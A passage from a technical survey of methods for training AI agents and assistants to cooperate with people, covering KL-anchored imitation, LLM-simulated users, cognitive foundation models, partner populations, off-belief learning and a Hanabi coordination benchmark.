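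A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the anchor does in only about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student like this. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from the anchor that imitates them. But they did not measure how real teachers behave, and they note that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theoretical argument.

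An agent may be able to extrapolate the reward to a new situation without being able to extrapolate normal behaviour, just as people can often judge an outcome without being able to predict the steps towards it. A passenger, for example, may be happy to arrive safely by a route they would never have chosen. Comparing summaries of whole conversations as well as individual words might also help, though this still needs testing. A mutual silence to which Mixtral assigns a high probability line by line would look odd in a summary.

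### Remedies and what they assume

More varied data help if they vary in the right respects. Zhang and colleagues show this in a simulated game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents from self-play with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Agents from self-play with many goal positions didn't have that problem, but they did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goals and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with variety in both.

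Researchers could cover situations that the cooperator itself creates by using the version of DAgger that Carroll and colleagues suggested, which collects new games between people and the current cooperator. In other fields, getting labels from an expert is often the most demanding part of DAgger. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that in scheduling and similar problems, labelling can mean solving a hard optimisation problem at every decision. A model of people doesn't need an expert to work out correct answers, because whatever a person does is the right label. But each newly trained cooperator may again lead people into new situations.

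Uncertainty estimates could show when a cooperator's model of its partner is unreliable. A common method is to train an ensemble and check where its members disagree, on the assumption that models disagree when they lack data. Rudner and colleagues' results show that this can fail. It may also fail when modelling people. If every member learned from the same games between experts, all of them may confidently predict that a beginner will understand an expert's hint.

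*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports better results in simulated control tasks with faulty or noisy sensors. Each ensemble member learns from the group's combined action, which gives more weight to the less uncertain members, so no expert has to step in. The ensembles recovered only when training had randomly hidden parts of the input from their members. The method assumes that some members still have good information, which is reasonable if one sensor breaks but less so if the partner has a habit that no member has seen.

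Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. Suppose three such hypotheses give a usual hint probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 1, and a strange hint 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The anchor gives 0.90 to the usual hint and 0 to the strange one. With the remaining probability of 0.10, it asks for help, which assumes that someone nearby knows the answer. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this anchor is also within that divergence of the person.

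This imitator comes from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which proves that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. But computing the anchor exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues had no good approximation to test. A cooperative game may also offer no way to ask for help. Hanabi forbids questions, and an Overcooked partner has to act at every step.

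Practical methods for deciding when to ask for help have had mixed results. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) gave an agent that had mastered its training tasks unfamiliar ones, along with an expert that could take control at a penalty. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back, across 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the test conditions. The experts were simulated and were good at the new tasks, whereas a real teammate may be as unprepared as the agent.

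A few steps of search, as in piKL3, let an agent check its options in the actual situation instead of relying on what a network learned elsewhere. If the search looks k steps ahead, the partner model's errors over those steps can distort the estimated value of an action by at most εk·Vmax. With ε = 0.01, that is 5% of the maximum for k = 5, but 200% for a full game of 200 steps, which makes the bound useless. The search also has to estimate the value of the position after step k, and if that estimate comes from training with the same partner model, it includes the model's longer-term errors.

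Search also requires an accurate simulator of the game and a partner model that is right about the next few moves. It can reveal that an action would burn a soup or lose the last life, but if the partner model wrongly predicts that the person will understand a hint, search won't reveal the misunderstanding. Even a small error in the partner model can cause failure. Carroll and colleagues' planner got stuck in loops with a proxy that differed only slightly from its model.

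## Language models as simulated people

The human priors described so far need recordings of people doing the task, or something close to it, but a large language model may not. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. That text includes complaints, negotiations and requests for help, so a model that predicts it well has learned something about how people with different aims and knowledge express themselves. A researcher can describe a person in the prompt, such as an impatient customer who wants a refund and has lost the receipt, and have the model write what the customer says next.

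In the notation used earlier, this is a partner model μ̂(u|h, g, c), where u is the user's next message, h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal, and c is a description of their knowledge and temper. The description c plays the same role as z in GAMMA, but a researcher writes it in words instead of training an encoder to learn it from games.

The training text records what people write, which is only part of what they do. Few people write down how they get past each other in a small kitchen. Most simulators also use a model that developers have trained further to be a helpful assistant, which makes it poorly suited to playing a confused customer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, while a role-playing model tends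 to be predictable.

### The pretrained model as anchor

A language model can also constrain the assistant's own words. When developers tune an assistant by reinforcement learning, they commonly add a KL penalty that keeps it close to the model they started from. That model has usually been trained on some example answers after pretraining, but its predictions about wording still come mostly from human text.

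The penalty adds up over the tokens in a reply. If the tuned assistant writes a 200-token reply and gives each token it writes a probability 5% higher than the anchor does, the divergence is 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8 nats. This is close to the smaller budget that Cohen and colleagues gave their teacher. A slight difference in style therefore incurs much the same penalty as a strange habit such as falling silent.

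Some methods build the anchor into the training objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of replies to the same conversation, a preferred reply m⁺ and a rejected one m⁻. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward as r(m) = β log(π(m)/π₀(m)) + C, where π₀ is the anchor, β is the strength of the penalty and C is the same for every reply to that conversation. If the probability that m⁺ wins is σ(r(m⁺) − r(m⁻)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then C cancels, and training can minimise

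−log σ(β log(π(m⁺)/π₀(m⁺)) − β log(π(m⁻)/π₀(m⁻))).

The assistant therefore gets credit only for preferring m⁺ more strongly than the anchor did. An anchor of this kind helps keep replies readable but does not predict how the user will respond, so training needs a simulated user for that.

### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows

Assistants often answer a vague request by guessing what the user meant. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, attribute this to training that rewards each reply on its own, since a clarifying question achieves nothing until the user answers it. Their method simulates the next part of the conversation and scores the reply by how things turn out:

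1. Take a conversation h and a candidate reply m.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, play the user while the assistant continues the conversation for up to two more turns.
3. Score the whole conversation.
4. Do this three times and average the scores.

The average estimates E[R(h, m, f | g)], where f is the simulated future and g the user's goal. The score R is

R = S − min(λN, 1) + J.

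S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code works. N is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement. For coding and mathematics, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty is half a point per 1,000 tokens, capped at one point.

Suppose one reply guesses and another asks a question. The guess leads to wrong code in all three simulations, after 1,200 tokens, with J = 0.5, so it scores 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. The question leads to working code in two of the three, after 800 tokens, with J = 0.8, so it scores 0.67 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.07. In a similar example from Wu and colleagues, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also strips out common words, which the user did not want. That reply scores higher than asking first when judged on immediate helpfulness,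 but lower when the rest of the conversation is simulated.

The simulated user receives the finished article or correct solution it is supposed to want, with instructions to reveal its wishes gradually, put in little effort and sometimes make mistakes. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the assistant to generate 500 training conversations per task, ranking alternative replies by the score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on these conversations, then trained some versions further on simulations with Llama itself as the assistant.

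The tasks were to recreate 100 articles from the website Medium and solve 600 coding problems and 200 hard mathematics problems. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO on its own simulated conversations. Article scores measure overlap with the target text, and a language model rated interactivity.

| | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
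|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: overlap | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Articles: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the prompted model. In mathematics the gain is four percentage points, or eight problems out of 200, which could be chance. The gains in interactivity are much larger, but the training reward included a rating of a similar quality. The same model also simulated the user in both training and testing.

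Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding on one new task, without further training. The task was to answer questions about short passages, and some of the questions were ambiguous. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%, so part of what carried over was a general tendency to ask.

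In the study with people, 201 Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the comparison assistants, and workers finished 10.4% sooner with it than with the original model. Some workers complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

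This is good evidence that an assistant trained with simulated users can please real ones. It is less clear what caused the improvement, because the small model also learned from conversations in which the much stronger GPT-4o was the assistant. Wu and colleagues compared different rewards only in simulation, where looking ahead in the conversation worked better than scoring only the immediate reply. They also didn't vary the simulated user, so we can't tell from the study whether a more realistic one would have worked better.

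### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues ran that comparison by training copies of one assistant, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, with the same judges and learning algorithm but different simulated users. The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to play a user. A second version began with a real person's opening message, and a third added a personality such as "be impatient". The last was the same 14-billion-parameter model trained by behaviour cloning on text, which meant fine-tuning it on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

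Each of 283 people chose a writing task and saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. The last row of the table comes from WildBench, a benchmark built from other WildChat conversations, in which language models checked each reply against a list of requirements. All figures are win rates against the untrained assistant.

| | Simple role-play | Role-play with real opening | Role-play with personality | Fine-tuned on real users |
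|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 50.6% | not tested | not tested | 58.1% |
| WildBench | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |

People detected no improvement from training with the simple role-player (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), even though the assistant's score with that role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. With the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did at least as well with each role-player as the assistant trained with that role-player. One would expect this pattern if the role-players cover only a narrow part of what people do.

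Replacing the role-playing model with a newer, larger one of 32 billion parameters changed the WildBench win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where a correct answer matters more than a good conversation.

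WildBench favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, since both come from WildChat. The test with people doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing and left out the better role-players. It also didn't retest CollabLLM, which used a different simulator, a larger assistant and a reward that included task success. Role-playing may be good enough in that setup. Still, Suh and colleagues note that earlier work on training assistants, including tutors that practise with simulated students, has consistently relied on role-playing models. A high score with the simulator used in training is weak evidence that such an assistant will help people.

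### How simulated users differ from real ones

Direct comparisons with real users have found that role-playing models are too polite. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users in tests of AI agents and found words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. The simulated users also asked questions about twice as often. Telling them to be less polite closed part of the gap. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated customers were also too polite when something had gone wrong with an order, whereas real customers are blunt and often confrontational in that situation.

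Simulated users also volunteer too much detail. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of human turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent that gets all the details at once never has to work out what is missing, so the simulation becomes an "easy mode". *TRACER* (2026) reports information overload in 78% to 87% of cases for simulators based on Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao models. However, *Lost in Simulation* found that humans and simulated users wrote similar numbers of words per turn, so the excess length depends on the model or the setting.

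Simulators fine-tuned on real conversations can still reveal information too quickly. UserLM-8b learned from WildChat users, much like Suh and colleagues' best simulator, but in the Sim2Real comparison it gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per turn as people did. People chatting with ChatGPT rarely have an order number to give, so a model may learn little from their conversations about how customers reveal one. TRACER's own 7-billion-parameter simulator, trained for multi-turn conversations, came closer to the gradual way customers give out information.

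When an assistant is trained with simulated users, errors in how they react to its replies are probably worse than errors in their average manner. Suppose real users object to 30% of replies that challenge their opinion and 10% of those that endorse it, while simulated users object to 12% and 10%. An assistant trained with these simulated users would learn that contradicting people makes them only slightly more likely to object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) measures this error with the stance gap D. To calculate D, take the change in simulated users' objection rate between endorsing and challenging replies, and subtract the same change for real users. In the example, D is 2 − 20 = −18 percentage points.

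The comparison used real WildChat conversations up to the same point. Its main GPT simulator changed its pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude came closer to real users, so the problem isn't inherent to language models. The main simulator objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong, and it corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Adding real examples to the prompt did not help, but using the prompt to limit what the simulated user knew did.

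*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulators could not reproduce declining interest in the customers whose interest did decline. Because the failure is specific to those customers, making every simulated customer a little ruder would not fix it. Training an assistant with customers who always stay gives it no incentive to learn when it is annoying them.

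All of these comparisons studied the simulation. None trained an assistant with it, so they identify likely problems for training without measuring the damage.

### Centaur: a model tuned on psychology experiments

Fine-tuning can also use records of people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B. The data, called Psych-101, contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The training loss counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so the resulting model, Centaur, is a behavioural clone that reads its tasks as text.

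The main measure is cross-entropy, where lower is better. For participants held out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised cognitive models 0.56. These correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 for the person's actual choice.

Binz and colleagues then moved away from the training experiments:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
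| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The participants in these studies were also new, so Centaur had to generalise to new people and new tasks together, though the first two tasks closely resembled ones in the data. The logical reasoning result is weaker than it looks. The questions came from a law school entrance test whose items normally have five options. If these did too, random guessing would score ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

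A partner model has to generate whole games, which is harder than predicting the next choice in a game that a person is playing. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that usually repeats the last choice. If someone makes 100 choices and switches once, predicting that each choice will match the one before is right 98 times out of 99, but a model that always follows this rule never switches when it plays on its own.

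In one game, one of two options pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds, and then the odds swap. Centaur predicted a simple learning algorithm's recorded choices in this game better than Llama did, but it adapted to the swap less when playing alone, and in some runs it never switched. Because the recorded choices didn't come from people, this test alone can't show how far Centaur is from human play. In a card-sorting test with human data, which was not in Centaur's training set, Centaur made many more errors than people did.

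The two groups disagree about the horizon task, where people explore more if they have six choices left instead of one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of choices left as people do, or show the usual improvement as the game went on. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often each choice was the best one. Binz and colleagues looked at an estimate of exploration and at total reward, which can be similar for two players who play differently.

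Other critics doubt that Centaur uses the task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A person given that order would have pressed J, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of its advantage to patterns in people's successive choices. Centaur did better with the correct instructions, so it doesn't ignore them completely. But patterns in past choices are of little use for predicting how someone will respond to a cooperator that behaves in a new way.

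According to Science (2025), critics also objected that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. A cooperator trained with such a partner could learn to rely on a memory that people don't have.

Nobody in this work trained a cooperator with Centaur, but later models make doing so more practical. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.25 on one planning task outside its training data, compared with Centaur's 0.46, and about the same as Centaur on another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses individual style, using data from people who each did several tasks. A person's behaviour in one task improved predictions of their choices in another, even for people held out of training. A cooperator could use such a model to apply what it learns about a teammate to a new task.

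### Collaborators and rehearsals without training

Language models can also act as the collaborator, with no training on simulated partners. For *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) built a game in which two players change the colours of boxes to match a set of targets. Each player starts with a different tool, such as an axe or a pickaxe, so neither can finish alone. Language models played with each other and with people, using a fixed set of commands to move and speak.

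The researchers looked for signs that the models kept track of their partner, such as planning around the partner's actions or asking for clarification. Language-model judges consistently found these behaviours, and their agreement with human annotators ranged from fair to substantial. People liked that the agents took initiative and explained their plans, but wanted faster and more human-like responses. An agent can talk about its partner's plans without predicting them well, so a direct test would compare its predictions with the partner's next moves.

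*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps someone organise a seminar series by writing to possible speakers. Before sending real emails, the organiser can practise with invitees simulated by a language model, such as a famous professor who seldom replies. A simulated day takes a minute or two. If an invitee asks to speak by video and no rule covers this, the system stops and asks the organiser, then saves the answer as a rule. The organiser's corrections change the written policies, email templates and conditions for stopping, but not the language model itself.

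In a two-day laboratory study, 10 people became more comfortable delegating to the system and relied on it more, though they still wanted control over unusual cases. Long and colleagues also tried it in three real deployments. Rehearsal can bring up requests that the organiser had not thought of, but if the simulated invitees are as patient as the simulated customers were, it won't show whether a third reminder would annoy a real professor.

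## Methods that use no human data, and how they compare

Clones, generative models and prompted language models all learn about people from records of human behaviour. Several other methods use no such records. Some train the cooperator with enough variety that it should be prepared for a human partner, and one prevents it from forming private codes. If these methods work well enough, there is little reason to pay to collect human games.

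### Populations of simulated partners

Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains a cooperator with many self-play agents and earlier versions of them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents from different random seeds. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave 96 partners. These partners no longer learn, so the cooperator must do all the adapting.

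FCP performed much worse without the less skilled versions. In simulated games of 540 steps, FCP and a human proxy made an average of 10.6 deliveries, but only 4.7 when the training population contained only fully trained agents. With untrained partners instead of the human proxy, the same change reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. One likely reason is that people often stand still, as Strouse and colleagues saw in their study with people, and fully trained agents rarely do. A cooperator trained only with skilled partners may wait for a stationary person to move.

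In that study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents in random order. Teams with FCP made more deliveries than teams with any other agent, including the best response to a clone (p < .001), and people preferred FCP to all the other agents. FCP also divided its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

This result counts against human priors, but the human prior in the comparison was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and gave the training clone half of that data. Carroll and colleagues' clones had learned from half of 12 to 17 games of the same length. The comparison also set a population against a single clone, so the number of partners differed as well as the source of their behaviour. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which is roughly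 what Liang and colleagues later did with human-adaptive sampling.

Separate training runs can still produce agents with similar habits, so later methods reward agents directly for differing from each other. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, gives agents a bonus for population entropy, the entropy of their average policy. If two agents always turn left at a junction, this entropy is 0. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, it is about 0.69 (log 2). Two agents that each turn at random also get 0.69, so the bonus encourages erratic behaviour as well as different habits.

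Agents can also behave differently and still work well together, but such differences teach the cooperator little about conflicting conventions. CoMeDi therefore looks for agents that score badly with one another. An agent can exploit this goal by making a test move, called a handshake, and sabotaging the game if its partner doesn't respond as a copy would. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* discourages this with mixed-play, in which agents continue in self-play from situations they reached partly with other partners, so sabotage lowers their score. In its study with people, the resulting cooperator beat earlier methods and played as well as expert humans.

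Zhang and colleagues measured how varied such populations are. They subtracted the average entropy of the individual policies from the entropy of the average policy, so that randomness within a policy does not count as variety. The pair with opposite habits still scores 0.69, but the two random agents score 0. Across the five standard kitchens, CoMeDi's population scored 0.43, MEP's 0.34 and FCP's 0.31. However, a very varied population can still leave out what people do, and more variety did not mean better play with people. In Liang and colleagues' study, the cooperator that trained directly with MEP's population outscored the one that trained with CoMeDi's in both kitchens.

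### Partners with human limits

The variety in those populations comes from random seeds, unfinished training or a bonus, none of which has much to do with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) instead gives simulated partners limits that psychologists have measured in people. The game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. The cooperator controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters.

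Each partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its key presses take effect 60 to 80 milliseconds after it chooses them. It must then wait another 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can act again. Like human reaction times, the delays vary around these averages and are occasionally long.

The partners also miss small changes. A partner registers a change in the craft's speed only once it reaches a set percentage, between 7% and 11% depending on the partner. With a threshold of 10%, a partner that last registered a speed of 2 units acts as if the speed were still 2 until it reaches 2.2. A similar rule applies to tilt. For very slow movements the threshold stops shrinking, because a fixed percentage would let the partner detect changes too small for a human to see. Simmons and colleagues trained 45 partners under different limits, all for the same reward.

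To check whether these partners play like people, they had 20 colleagues fly the craft alone from the same ten starting positions as the agents, then compared 22 features of play. On their distance measure, two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 apart, while constrained agents were 4.1 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.4. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, constrained agents 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while constrained agents took 131 and ordinary agents 146. The limits reproduce how long people hold down a side thruster much better than they reproduce when people decide to press it.

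The cooperators that trained with constrained partners averaged 203 points with new partners of that kind and 267 with three other kinds. Cooperators from population-based training and FCP instead scored 35 and 48 points lower, respectively, with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with familiar ones. Simmons and colleagues conclude that their cooperators depend less on how their training partners were made. However, constrained partners are the hardest for every cooperator, so scores were bound to rise with other kinds. When methods were compared on kinds of partner that neither had trained with, all three scored about the same. Practising with slow and imprecise partners therefore seems to do no harm, but whether it helps cooperators work with people has yet to be tested, in a planned study with 100 participants.

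The idea is attractive for new tasks because people's reaction times carry over from one task to another, so a designer could add these limits to a task that nobody has recorded people doing. But the limits don't cover conventions or preferences, and they would make little difference in a game like Hanabi, where players have time to think.

### Varying the task as well as the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) returned to plain self-play but trained across many kitchens. While FCP maximises the average score over many partners in one kitchen, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) maximises the average of Vₘ(π, π) over many kitchens m, with a copy of the cooperator as the only partner. A program generates each kitchen by taking the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, placing the pots, onions, plates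 and serving counters at random, and rotating the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five originals from training.

Training in many kitchens can help an agent work with new partners, even though it only ever plays with itself. Jha and colleagues argue that an agent trained in a single kitchen can memorise a sequence such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact", and two copies can rely on each other to follow it. In a kitchen neither has seen, they have no memorised sequence to follow, so each has to respond to where things are and what the other cook is doing. Agents trained in many kitchens also meet a far wider range of situations, which Gessler and colleagues found useful in itself.

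Eighty people tested the agents in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. CEC had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher than FCP agents that had trained in the kitchen where they were tested (p < .001). It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in the test kitchen. E3T is a self-play method that adds random moves to the partner's play and teaches the cooperator to predict its partner's actions. People still rated CEC the more adaptive and less frustrating partner, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that follows a person's plan will score lower when the plan is poor.

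Self-play across many tasks can still produce private habits, as it did in the game with movable goals described earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore also varied the partner in their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They trained six self-play agents across random kitchens, saved an early, middle and late version of each, and trained the cooperator with these versions as partners, again across random kitchens.

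The cooperator is also trained to predict the next state of the game, s′. Its memory network condenses the game so far into a vector z, and the added loss is −log p(s′|z, a), where a is the cooperator's own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so accurate predictions require z to contain information about the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction task.

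A simple classifier could identify from z whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with people, the players it labelled "late" reported the most Overcooked experience on average, though the labels matched experience only loosely. The cooperator also used this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but with a less skilled partner it tended to choose a pot that needed only one more onion, which ensured that at least one soup would start cooking.

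In the study with people, 73 participants each played one game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC, and PACE, which rewards a cooperator for identifying its partner. Unlike CECP and CEC, the other four agents had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Participants also found CECP more adaptive and less obstructive.

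That is good evidence that CECP generalises to new people and new kitchens at once, although the kitchens were only moderately new. The generator reuses the walls of the standard kitchens, so only the arrangement of objects was new to CECP, and the recipe and rules stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues describe populations of eight agents for the rival methods, a quarter of the number that Strouse and colleagues used, which may have put FCP at a disadvantage.

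None of the five methods compared with CECP used human data. The study did not test GAMMA or PPO-BC, so it doesn't show whether CECP outperforms a human prior, even in a kitchen for which human games exist.

### Off-belief learning

Hanabi players also have to work out what a partner meant by a hint, and there are far more possible codes than any population could contain. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent that doesn't rely on a code. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If π₀ acts at random, the choice of hint carries no information. A hint of "green" tells the agent which cards are green, but not that its partner wants it to play one. The paper calls such a policy grounded.

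A small game from the paper shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with their copies. But "on" may mean cat in one training run and dog in another, so agents from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he declines and gets 0.5. For Alice, using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier, which lets a Bob from any training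 run guess correctly.

More formally, the value of action a after history h is

Q(a|h) = E[return after a, if everyone then follows π₁],

where the average is over the hidden cards that are likely given h if π₀ chose all the past actions. The new policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a|h)/T), where T is a small constant.

For a given π₀ and T, this has only one solution. On the last turn, Q depends only on beliefs about the hidden cards, and π₀ fixes those beliefs. That determines π₁ on the last turn, which determines Q on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Two laboratories that begin with the same π₀ should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from training errors. Ordinary self-play can settle on any of many self-consistent codes, because its beliefs depend on the policy it is still learning.

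Designers can repeat the procedure with the grounded policy as the new π₀. The level 2 agent assumes that past hints came from a player who shares useful facts, so it infers that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human clone learned from games on BoardGameArena.

| Agent | With its copy | With a separate run | With a human clone |
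|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent that uses no conventions can score almost 21 of 25 points when paired with a copy of itself. Most of the later improvement with the clone comes at level 2. This fits the method's assumption that people start from the literal meaning of a hint and reason only a few steps beyond it.

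*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) provides some support for that assumption. It compares humans with off-belief agents using the gap between predicted and actual failed plays, described earlier. On the conventions that both use, humans did no better than level 2. But the humans used conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did, so the resemblance is only partial.

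Off-belief learning is less suited to Overcooked. In a one-step game where both players act at once, such as the lever game, it reduces to self-play and can settle on any of the equally good solutions. A designer can treat simultaneous moves as if one came first, but the resulting policy may depend on the order. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't capture how people adapt to each other during a game.

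### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues set up puts most of these approaches, with and without human data, in front of the same human-like partners. Their method for building the partners, HDR-IPPO, starts with a clone h of the human games. It then trains a copy of the clone in self-play to minimise

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(h ‖ π),

where L is the usual PPO loss. The researchers set λ to 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones. The clones learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games.

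Self-play made the clones far more reliable. When playing with copies of themselves, the plain clones lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of two-player games, and in 76% and 66% of three-player games. The finished proxies did so in less than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, close to the 23.1 that people averaged in the recorded games. The three-player proxies averaged about 21, compared with 22.9 for people.

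The researchers also checked that the proxies still played like people. In held-out two-player games, the proxies' top choice matched the human move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones' did. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game examined move by move, they followed the website's conventions 88% of the time. In a separate test, an agent trained the same way but with λ = 0 scored well with a copy of itself but matched only 33% of human moves and cooperated poorly with the clone.

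Entrants receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. They register in advance, then play 1,000 games in each setting with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their own entries on 1,000 human games in each setting and kept the rest for validation. The table gives the average scores they published in 2025. The leaderboard is open to new entries, so the order may have changed.

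| Agent | Human games for training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| HDR-IPPO | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
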